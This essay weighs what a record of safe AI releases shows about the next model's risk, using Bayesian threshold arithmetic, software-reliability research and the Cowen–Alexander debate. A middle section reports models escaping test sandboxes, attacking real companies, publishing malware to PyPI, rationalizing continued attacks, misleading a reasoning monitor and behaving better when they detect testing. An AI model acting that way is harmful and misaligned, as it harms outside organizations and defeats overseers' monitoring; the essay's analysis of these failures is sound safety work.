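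The doctor was never wrong, because she only said that each new dose might be the dangerous one. Alexander thinks opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, made the patient's mistake. As he describes it, they said that safety advocates had worried about models that took 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, then about models that took 10^24, and were now worrying about 10^25. He compares each larger model to a higher dose.

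The analogy works only if the danger grows with the dose. Alexander contrasts it with a pundit who warns before every election that one party will end democracy if it wins. That danger has no reason to grow from one election to the next, so the pundit's failed predictions should count against her.

Every drug is toxic at some dose, and Alexander thinks AI must become dangerous at some level too. He would be surprised if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is reasonable, but AI could do both without causing a catastrophe, since society might recover and learn from the attacks. A catastrophic level of AI is therefore less certain to exist than a toxic dose of a drug, and some of Alexander's readers complained that he had assumed what was in dispute.

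Other readers asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. She can answer if she says in advance which doses might be dangerous. Suppose she is 99% sure that one of 1,000 increasing doses is the first fatal one, and thinks each equally likely. After the patient survives ten doses, she should still be almost 99% sure. After he survives 990, she should be only about 50% sure, because only ten doses remain that could be the first fatal one.

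It is hard to agree on a scale for comparing earlier AI models with the next one. The scale could be calendar time, computing power or the amount of training data, and the same model could be near the end of one scale and in the middle of another.

### Predictions and calls for care

How much a false alarm should count against someone depends on the probability they gave. Suppose you start with equal trust in two people. One says each new model has a certain chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other says the chance is zero. Five models then come out, and none causes a catastrophe.

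| Chance the first person gave for each model | Your trust in that person after five safe models |
|---|---|
| 2% | 47% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.001% |

After five safe models, someone who gave each a 90% chance of disaster has very little credibility, but someone who gave each a 2% chance has lost almost none, because her forecast made five safe models likely.

The best-known early alarm about a language model was of the milder kind. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full model and its code, citing potential misuse. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs, but that longer passages often turned into gibberish. Many academics thought OpenAI's concern was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial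 version, and the full one months after that.

OpenAI said that people might misuse GPT-2 and wanted to find out more before releasing it to everyone, but it didn't predict that the model would do great harm. Supporters of SB 1047 were likewise asking for tests. Anyone who lists these episodes as failed predictions has to show that somebody gave a high probability of harm and that the harm didn't happen.

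Someone who relies on this defense, and says every model might be dangerous without ever saying how likely that is, can't be wrong, but she also doesn't help her listeners judge how worried to be. They can fairly ask her for a probability, or for a result that would make her less worried.

### Two ways to learn from five safe models

Suppose developers release five models, each more capable than the last, and none causes a catastrophe. Your conclusion about the sixth should depend on how you think the danger works.

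One could assume that every release carries the same unknown risk of causing a catastrophe. If all values of that risk start out equally likely, the rule of succession gives the first release a 1/2 chance of causing one. After five safe releases, it gives the sixth a 1/7 chance. Hardly anyone would start at 1/2, but with most other starting points the estimated risk would also fall after safe releases.

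Or you might think there is a danger threshold, a level of capability above which a model can cause a catastrophe. Suppose you give a 50% chance that the threshold lies in the next ten equal steps of capability, with each step equally likely, and a 50% chance that there is no threshold in that range. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each release goes up one step and the first model to reach the threshold causes a catastrophe.

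Suppose there are 20 equally likely worlds. Ten have no threshold, and the other ten have one at step 1, step 2 and so on up to step 10. The first release causes a catastrophe in one world out of 20, or 5%. Five safe releases rule out five worlds, which leaves 15. Only five of those have a threshold, so the probability of a threshold falls from 50% to 33%. But one of the 15 has its threshold at step 6, so the risk of catastrophe from the sixth release is 6.7%, up from 5% for the first.

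| Safe releases so far | Risk of the next release, if the risk is constant | Chance that there is a threshold in the range | Risk of the next release, if there may be a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 47% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk is constant, every release tests the same thing, so one safe release is evidence that the next will be safe. If danger may instead begin at a threshold, a safe fifth release shows only that the threshold had not been reached by then. It gives no reason to think that the sixth release is safer than the seventh.

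It is like looking for your keys in a desk with ten drawers when you may have left them at work. Five empty drawers make it less likely that the keys are in the desk. But if they are, they must be in one of the five remaining drawers, so each of those is now twice as likely to hold them. The same two effects apply to AI. The risk of the next step is 50% × 1/10, or 5%, at the start, and 33% × 1/5, or 6.7%, after five safe steps.

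The increase is small, and it depends on assuming that the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. If you spread the same 50% over a hundred steps, the risk of the next release stays at about 0.5% after five safe ones. You might instead think that a threshold, if there is one, always has a 10% chance of being at the next step, however many steps have been safe. The risk then falls from 5% to 3.7% after five safe releases. It would rise faster than in the table if you thought thresholds were more likely at higher levels of capability.

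Under some beliefs about a threshold, the safety record is therefore reassuring, but none of these calculations justifies dismissing the next warning after only five safe models. However, people who worry about a threshold have to accept the last row of the table. If they said the threshold lay within ten steps and all ten were safe, they were wrong. They may believe it lies within the next ten, but they need a reason for moving it.

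The size of the next step matters more than the number of safe steps before it. If the sixth model advances by three steps at once, it crosses the threshold in three of the 15 remaining worlds, so the risk is 20% instead of 6.7%.

Constant risk is a reasonable assumption when people keep using one model for the same kind of work, since future conversations will be much like past ones. The threshold calculation is the better guide to a model with new abilities, but it is still a simplification, because the harm a model can do also depends on how many people use it and what they connect it to.

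### What failure-free testing shows

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to rely on software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a program was that reliable.

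Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and you had no opinion beforehand about how reliable it was. In their analysis, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is 1,000/(1,000 + *t*). So it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To be 50% confident that it would last another billion hours, you would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

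Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of extreme reliability after a test must have been confident of it before the test. In one of their examples, an engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe before testing that the system is that reliable.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. One military-style command and control system's average time between failures rose during testing from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Making it 3.6 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

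A good record with similar products can add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if you ignore that problem, the rule of succession gives a development method that has succeeded five times out of five only a 6/7 chance of succeeding next time.

They are more hopeful about improving a product in small steps. If engineers redesign one weak part, test it and leave the new version in use for long enough, they can build justified trust over several generations. This works only if they understand how the parts affect each other. AI companies release models months apart, and training changes billions of numbers inside a model at once, so the companies can rarely show that only one part has changed.

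Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason to be careful with the drug-dose analogy. A bridge usually fails because some identifiable stress is too great, whereas software tends to fail when an unusual combination of events occurs, even if none of them is extreme. If AI is like other software, a dangerous failure may have little to do with how capable the model is, and treating capability as a dose will be a poor guide to when it happens.

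Ordinary failures are much easier to rule out. If a system completes 4,603 randomly chosen tasks without failing, a tester can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. An AI model with hundreds of millions of users completes that many tasks quickly. Its record is excellent evidence about common failures in everyday use, provided somebody would notice them.

### Replacing a system with a better one

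A developer may argue that the old model was safe and the new one is better designed, so the new one is at least as safe. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, worked out how much this kind of argument can support. They were considering cases such as replacing the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

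Littlewood and colleagues assume that the new system does the same job as the old one in the same conditions. The assessor knows something about how often the old system fails, and she has a certain degree of confidence that the new one fails no more often. She assumes nothing else about the new system. Many beliefs about its failure rate fit what she knows, and each implies an average failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the highest of these averages.

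Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and an assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If she is right, the new system fails at most as often as the old one. If she is wrong, it could fail every time. In the worst case, its overall chance of failing in an emergency is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, or about one in ten, which is about a hundred times the old rate.

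Testing the new system quickly lowers the worst-case average. In a slightly different case, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 times, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case average starts at 0.111, then falls to about 0.005 after ten tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after a thousand. But no number of successful tests can lower it below 0.001, because her stated beliefs don't rule out both systems failing exactly once in 1,000 times. To get below that, she needs reason to think that the old system might be far more reliable, or even free of faults.

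Littlewood and colleagues also considered an assessor who is completely certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. They found that she becomes overconfident if she starts with her beliefs about the old system and updates them with tests of the new one, although this might seem cautious to her. Suppose she thinks the old system either never fails or always fails, with equal probability. If she applies the same two possibilities to the new system, she will be certain after one successful test that it never fails. But a new system that fails once in 1,000 times would also be better than one that always fails, and it would almost certainly have passed the test.

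The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, and few people would expect a new AI model to fail every time. But almost all of the 0.1009 comes from the 10% doubt about the comparison rather than the old system's own failures, so a longer record for the old system would barely change the figure.

The assumption that the job stays the same is also doubtful for AI, since people give each new model harder tasks and more access to their computers. Even unchanged software can fail in new conditions. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but its different flight path produced numbers the software couldn't handle. The first Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

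### GPT-2 and gradual progress

OpenAI once pictured the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, as a single moment of transformation. In 2025, it wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems". If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it. It said its caution over GPT-2 made sense only if AGI would arrive suddenly.

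Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the decision about GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, the same gradual approach it now recommended. He added that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. Nolan reports that he was most concerned that the post seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could hold back a release.

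Brundage's argument is stronger. OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly to find out whether it was safe. It turned out to be fairly harmless, which shows that this early model was safe, but it doesn't show that checking was a mistake.

Gradual progress also doesn't imply that danger will arrive gradually. A river that rises an inch an hour can flood a town within minutes of reaching the top of the levee. In the threshold calculation, the risk of the next step went up even though all the steps were the same size. MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) that OpenAI never made clear what it meant by "continuous". It also says that OpenAI's plan for keeping superintelligence safe relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should be responsible for proving them.

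Gradual progress helps if small harms come before large ones. A patient who feels sick after 500 mg of a drug has a reason not to take 1,000 mg, a warning he would have missed if he had started at 1,000. Releasing models one after another gives a company a chance to see similar warning signs. It learns less if the first serious harm is the catastrophe, or if the warning signs are easy to miss.

The political scientist Robert Trager told Fortune that learning from releases works best when a company makes them often and changes little each time. He doubted that this would describe OpenAI's future systems. OpenAI's chief scientist later gave that doubt some support. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects that if AI development continues on its present path, the next few years will bring further jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and he calls for extreme caution. A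 company can still divide a large jump into several releases, but each has to be small enough, and stay in use long enough, for the company to learn from it.

In a 2025 post, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. But it did not say how anyone could recognize that shift, and a long series of safe releases would not reveal it.

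### Risk reports and their limits

In a more formal assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 might take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating covers only those models, and applying it to their successors would be a misuse of the report.

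A developer can easily treat evidence about known kinds of failure as evidence about all kinds by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, assessed a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company revised two passages to clarify that they covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not all future risks from misaligned AI. Any argument from earlier models has the same limit, because their record shows how often known kinds of failure occur but doesn't include kinds that nobody has seen yet.

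### Proving reliability on minor tasks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the record a system builds up on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. This record is better evidence than that of the system's predecessors because it comes from the same system. People come to trust new employees and new drivers in the same way.

Like other kinds of trial and error, this works only if the small tasks bring out the same failures as the large ones and somebody notices those failures and acts on them. Several incidents in 2026 tested both conditions.

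On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a sealed test environment. The models then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

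All three incidents happened in exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and got into a database that held several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. The third model,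 an internal Anthropic research model, broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognized that the target was real.

These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. They happened during tests, nobody has reported a disaster as a result, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. The company also believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. It had switched off the safeguards it normally applies to released models, and found that they would have blocked the three attacks.

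But Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behavior in a minor task to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, and in one case that didn't happen for months. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search had missed it, and the company found it only after further checks in August. By then, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had done similar things, and nobody could have used the January failure to prevent them because nobody knew about it.

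Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that the models would behave this badly. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and simulated and could not be solved within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added one, though it thinks other gaps probably remain. A model can have an excellent record on small tasks because none of them resembled the situation in which it fails.

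Good behavior in one respect may not extend to another. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's models never tried to trick people during the Hugging Face incident. They did, however, break into systems unrelated to their task.

### Reading a trend in the incidents

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, whereas the newest stopped. In July, Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. It also thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had seemingly mistaken real computers for part of the exercise.

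By September it had revised much of this view. Its researchers restarted the runs from various points to see what else the models might have done. In most of these reruns, the newest model continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

They also edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way that allowed it to continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

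In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is evidence of improvement in the behavior that went wrong. But Anthropic built the test after it knew what to look for, so the result shows that its newer models are less likely to repeat a known failure, not that they are safer in situations nobody has thought to test.

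### Clean records that reflect poor visibility

Before Anthropic investigated, its models appeared never to have broken into an outside system during a test, but this was because nobody had checked. Two of the three organizations in the July report had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not managed to reach the third.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic released a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. The report described some bad behavior, such as sending emails without permission, and said that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested and then behaved better. In a passage quoted by Upstox, the company said it did not think this was keeping it from learning about important alignment problems in the model. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems the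 month before. The model's ability to recognize tests was not what hid the break-in, so the company may have been right on that narrow point, but it did not know about the break-in, an important fact about the model, when it wrote the report.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety the more likely someone would have been to notice a problem. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has done something seriously wrong, and reviewers then search its records and find nothing.

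| Chance that the reviewers would find a real incident | Chance of an incident after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

A thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence of good behavior. A poor search that finds nothing leaves you almost where you began.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic made a much larger search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and then using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. It found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is far better evidence than the earlier absence of reported incidents, but AI reviewers can be misled. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led the monitor to conclude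 that everything was simulated.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without anyone intending it. Suppose a model takes 30 shortcuts in every 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then accidentally penalizes it during training for mentioning shortcuts. If the model still takes 30 shortcuts but mentions only five, someone who counts only the mentioned shortcuts will think it takes 75% fewer than before.

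OpenAI has tried to avoid this by not training its models on their written reasoning. Pachocki says the company is nevertheless becoming less able to rely on that reasoning. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

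If monitoring gets worse as models get more capable, each new model can seem safer than the last when it isn't. Suppose that three successive models each misbehave in 100 of every million tasks, and that monitors catch 80% of the cases for the first model, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The company will record 80 cases per million tasks, then 40, then 20. This apparent progress would make the next warning even easier to dismiss.

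Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed something similar in conventional software when they returned to their subject after two decades. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests, so the main limit was sometimes whether engineers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and judged the results, rather than the number of tests. Anthropic had more than 141,000 test runs, but its test environment, which was supposed to be sealed, was open to the internet, and its reviewers had not noticed.

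Companies can measure how good their monitoring is by testing it on known incidents. When Anthropic did this, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, while the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Testers can also plant fake incidents among real records and count how many the reviewers find. A company whose reviewers find half of them can use the middle row of the table above, at least for failures that resemble the planted ones.

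## What follows from not knowing

Past inventions and earlier models do not settle how dangerous the next AI system will be, and some people draw a conclusion from that uncertainty itself. Tyler Cowen did so in his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post comparing AI with the printing press. The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023).

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

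Cowen says that most Americans alive today have never lived through radical technological change, so they can't really imagine it. He thinks nobody is good at predicting its effects beyond the short term, including the heads of AI companies and the people who warn about them. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific story about AI's future as unlikely. He calls extinction a distant possibility, but he says the same of every other future.

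He also explains how careful people might talk themselves into pessimism. Destroying something is easier than creating it, and destruction is also easier to describe. In 1900, anyone could have described a car running over a child, but hardly anyone could have described traffic lights, driving tests and compulsory insurance. Someone who reasons about AI from a blank slate will likewise think of many ways for it to do damage and few ways for society to adapt, so the future looks worse the longer they reason. Cowen calls the result an "illusion of predictability".

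He is especially suspicious of long arguments built from unfamiliar concepts, and arithmetic partly supports this. If an argument has nine steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is only 13%. But even if the argument is wrong, the outcome can still happen in another way. A weak chess player, for example, can be fairly sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move.

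Cowen doesn't apply his agnosticism evenly. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about the long-term effects of a radical technology. He could defend this forecast by pointing out that fire and printing turned out well, but then he would be relying on the historical record rather than on the claim that nobody can foresee anything.

He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, people therefore face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI could at least help with other dangers. This is a fair reply if going without AI is about as dangerous as building it, but a loss of American dominance is a much smaller harm than extinction.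 People could also build AI more slowly instead of choosing between building it now and never building it.

### The alien starship

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander thinks people had already made this mistake about advanced AI when they assumed it was far away because they had no idea when it would arrive.

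He asks us to suppose that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

The accusation is slightly unfair, because Cowen never says that AI is certain to be fine. He calls extinction a distant possibility, and he has funded work on alignment. Alexander replies that "distant possibility" is too vague to be useful. It could mean 1% or 33%, and a speaker can use it to admit that the risk is above zero while implying that nobody needs to worry about it.

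Alexander tries three ways of turning Cowen's remarks into an argument. Cowen might mean that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should keep our estimate of the risk low until someone gives us a strong reason to raise it. But it's unclear which base rate to use. Nobody has a record of how alien starships behave, and the record for AI depends on what you compare it with.

A lack of proof that something is dangerous means little if nobody has investigated, as the early reassurances about the coronavirus showed. If he means that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero, he would also have to count the danger from the starship as zero, because nobody has proved that it is hostile.

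Cowen's later remarks are closest to this second reading. In April 2023 he responded to a paper arguing that natural selection favors AI over humans. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post about the exchange, quotes him saying he did not understand why the paper's author saw "so much force" in it. Cowen told readers to "model this" in the title of his own post. The next month he introduced an interview with the economist Russ Roberts in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). In a summary posted there, he argues that the worriers need to make a more convincing case. He also thinks they are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk.

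It is reasonable to ask for a better argument before raising your estimate of the danger. But a bad argument for danger is no reason to change the estimate, and Cowen still has to state his and justify it. Who should have to prove what before a government acts is a separate question.

### Why counting outcomes fails

Alexander's remaining reading is that AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is about 1%. He thinks this is roughly what Cowen means by putting extinction on a par with other distant possibilities.

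If you assume that all outcomes are equally likely, you can get almost any probability by changing how you list them. In the starship example, the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. They might prefer temperatures of 800°F and be on their way to Venus, they might have died long ago, or they might kill everyone. With this list of seven outcomes, the chance that everyone dies is one in seven.

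| How you list the outcomes | Number of outcomes | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred outcomes, one of them fatal | 100 | 1% |
| The seven above | 7 | 14% |
| The same seven, with the fatal one split into heat, poison, disease and bombardment | 10 | 40% |
| The aliens kill everyone, or they don't | 2 | 50% |

The starship is the same in every row. Alexander points out that the method assumes the listed scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. He asks whether aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years should count as a separate outcome.

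The rule behind this, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, is to give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to favor one over another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that it can lead to contradictions even without far-fetched scenarios. Suppose all you know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to two feet. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the next cube's sides are no longer than one foot. But you could equally well describe the cubes as having volumes of up to eight cubic feet. If you treat all volumes as equally likely, there is only a 12.5% chance that the next cube is no larger than one cubic foot, which is the same as its sides being no longer than one foot.

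Counting outcomes to work out their probabilities works for dice and shuffled cards, because the die's identical faces and the shuffling give us a reason to treat the outcomes as equally likely. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that extinction and each of the other listed outcomes of AI are equally likely.

Alexander comes close to the same mistake. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement like "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance. But suppose "greeblic", "dront" and "melp" are three different colors. Each statement about the color of bloxors would then get 50%, for an impossible total of 150%. His rule works only if you have already divided the possibilities into two equal parts. His more modest point still holds, that anyone who gives a very low probability must know something and should say what it is.

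### The same mistake in reverse

Some people who worry about AI also argue from ignorance. *Simple argument that AI poses danger*, an online essay, starts from the premises that AI will probably change life faster than anything before it and that such change is hard to steer. It concludes that AI could change the world in ways that are very bad for people. This does not overreach, because it claims only that such an outcome is possible, and a reader can accept it and still think the probability is tiny.

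The argument goes wrong if we treat a possible outcome as a probable one. People need oxygen, food and mild temperatures, and most ways of rearranging the Earth would provide none of these, but it doesn't follow that an AI powerful enough to rearrange it would probably kill us. That inference again treats every arrangement as equally likely. Most ways of arranging 40 tons of aluminum would not fly, but most airliners do, because engineers don't choose the arrangement at random.

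The number of deadly arrangements would matter if you had reason to think an AI would choose an arrangement without caring whether people survived. Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that smarter and faster systems would take control by default is one such reason, and people can look for evidence for or against it.

A person who knows nothing about a new technology can conclude that it is dangerous or that it is safe, depending on how they choose to divide the possible outcomes. This is the main argument that novelty is neutral. If you know only that an AI system is new, you have no more reason to call it dangerous than to call it safe.

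A single percentage is a poor way to express this kind of ignorance. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggests an alternative. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Before you roll it, you might ask three things:

- How much of the evidence supports a star? One face in six certainly has one, so 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
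- How much room does the evidence leave for a star? Four faces could have one, so 67%. He calls this Plausibility.
- How likely is a star? A third of the faces you have seen have one, so perhaps 33%.

The 33% comes from assuming that the hidden faces are like the visible ones. If you assumed instead that each hidden face had an even chance of having a star, you would expect two and a half stars on the die, and the answer would be 42%. The 17% and 67% don't depend on any such assumption.

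Lohn splits an opinion about AI into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and mean very different things. One might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. The other might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe and 0.3% certain of safety, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. The second person has only slight evidence, which favors safety by three to one. Someone who knew nothing would have 100% ignorance.

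This is a better description of what people know, but it isn't enough for them to decide what to do. Anyone who has to bet on the die still needs a number between 17% and 67%, and has to assume something about the hidden faces to get it.

### What ignorance can change

The one legitimate effect of ignorance on probabilities is to make you less sure that things will turn out about as you expect. An extreme outcome may then become more likely, even if your average expectation stays the same.

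Suppose you rank everything a new technology might do on a scale from worst to best, and your expectations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If catastrophe begins three standard deviations below the mean, its probability is 0.13%.

Now suppose you learn that the technology is less familiar than you thought, so you double the curve's standard deviation but keep the same mean. Catastrophe now begins 1.5 standard deviations below the mean instead of 3, and its probability rises from 0.13% to 6.7%, about 50 times as high. The chance of an equally extreme benefit rises by the same amount. The chance of something in between falls from 99.7% to 87%.

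The effect depends on where you started.

| Where catastrophe begins, in original standard deviations | Probability of catastrophe | Probability after doubling the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below the mean | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 2 below the mean | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1 below the mean | 16% | 31% |
| 1 above the mean | 84% | 69% |

The last row describes a pessimist, who expects even the average outcome to be a catastrophe. Greater uncertainty makes her less worried because it gives more weight to the possibility that she is wrong. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore a good reply to people who are nearly certain of disaster, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he counts among the extreme pessimists. It is an equally good reply to anyone who is nearly certain that AI is safe.

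The calculation assumes that the mean does not change. If the unfamiliar technology is also more promising, so that the mean rises by three of the original standard deviations, the probability of catastrophe remains 0.13%. The probability also depends on the shape of the curve. With a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, it starts at 0.7% and rises to 6%.

The largest assumption is that newness widens the curve of reasonable expectations at all. You can be sure that a new kind of board game won't end civilization, because you know enough about what board games can do. Newness widens the curve only when the unfamiliar part is something that limits the harm. Nobody has measured how much wider the curve should be for AI, so the 6.7% is an illustration and not an estimate of the risk.

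A system's newness doesn't show whether it is better or worse than you expected, but it can remove a reason for confidence. If you thought a catastrophe was very unlikely because you believed you understood the system, discovering that you don't understand it should raise your estimate of the risk.

### Speculative risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI causing a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions) a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

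They illustrate this with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, and the 2% came from measurement error. More observations settled the matter. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% can't settle the question by closer observation, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

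A risk that is speculative in this sense can be large or small. The risk from YR4 was speculative, and the asteroid might still have hit us. The 2% estimate was also useful while it lasted, because it gave astronomers a reason to devote more telescope time to the asteroid.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that the astronomers had a basis for their number and that AI forecasters don't. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases or by using a reliable model. Astronomers do both for asteroids in general, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither method is available for extinction from AI, and that the published numbers are therefore guesses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle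 half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions reveals very little about their skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before you could be 95% sure that the better one would be ahead. So no forecaster's track record can show whether they are right to put the chance of an event at 1% rather than one in a million.

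This is a strong argument against treating any particular number as a measurement. Poor evidence makes low estimates as doubtful as high ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but only for today's AI, not the future systems that worry people.

Officials still have to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.02%. Officials who reject it as not worth the money are treating the chance as lower than that, even if they never write down a number. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique events are useful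 in general and can be useful for policy.

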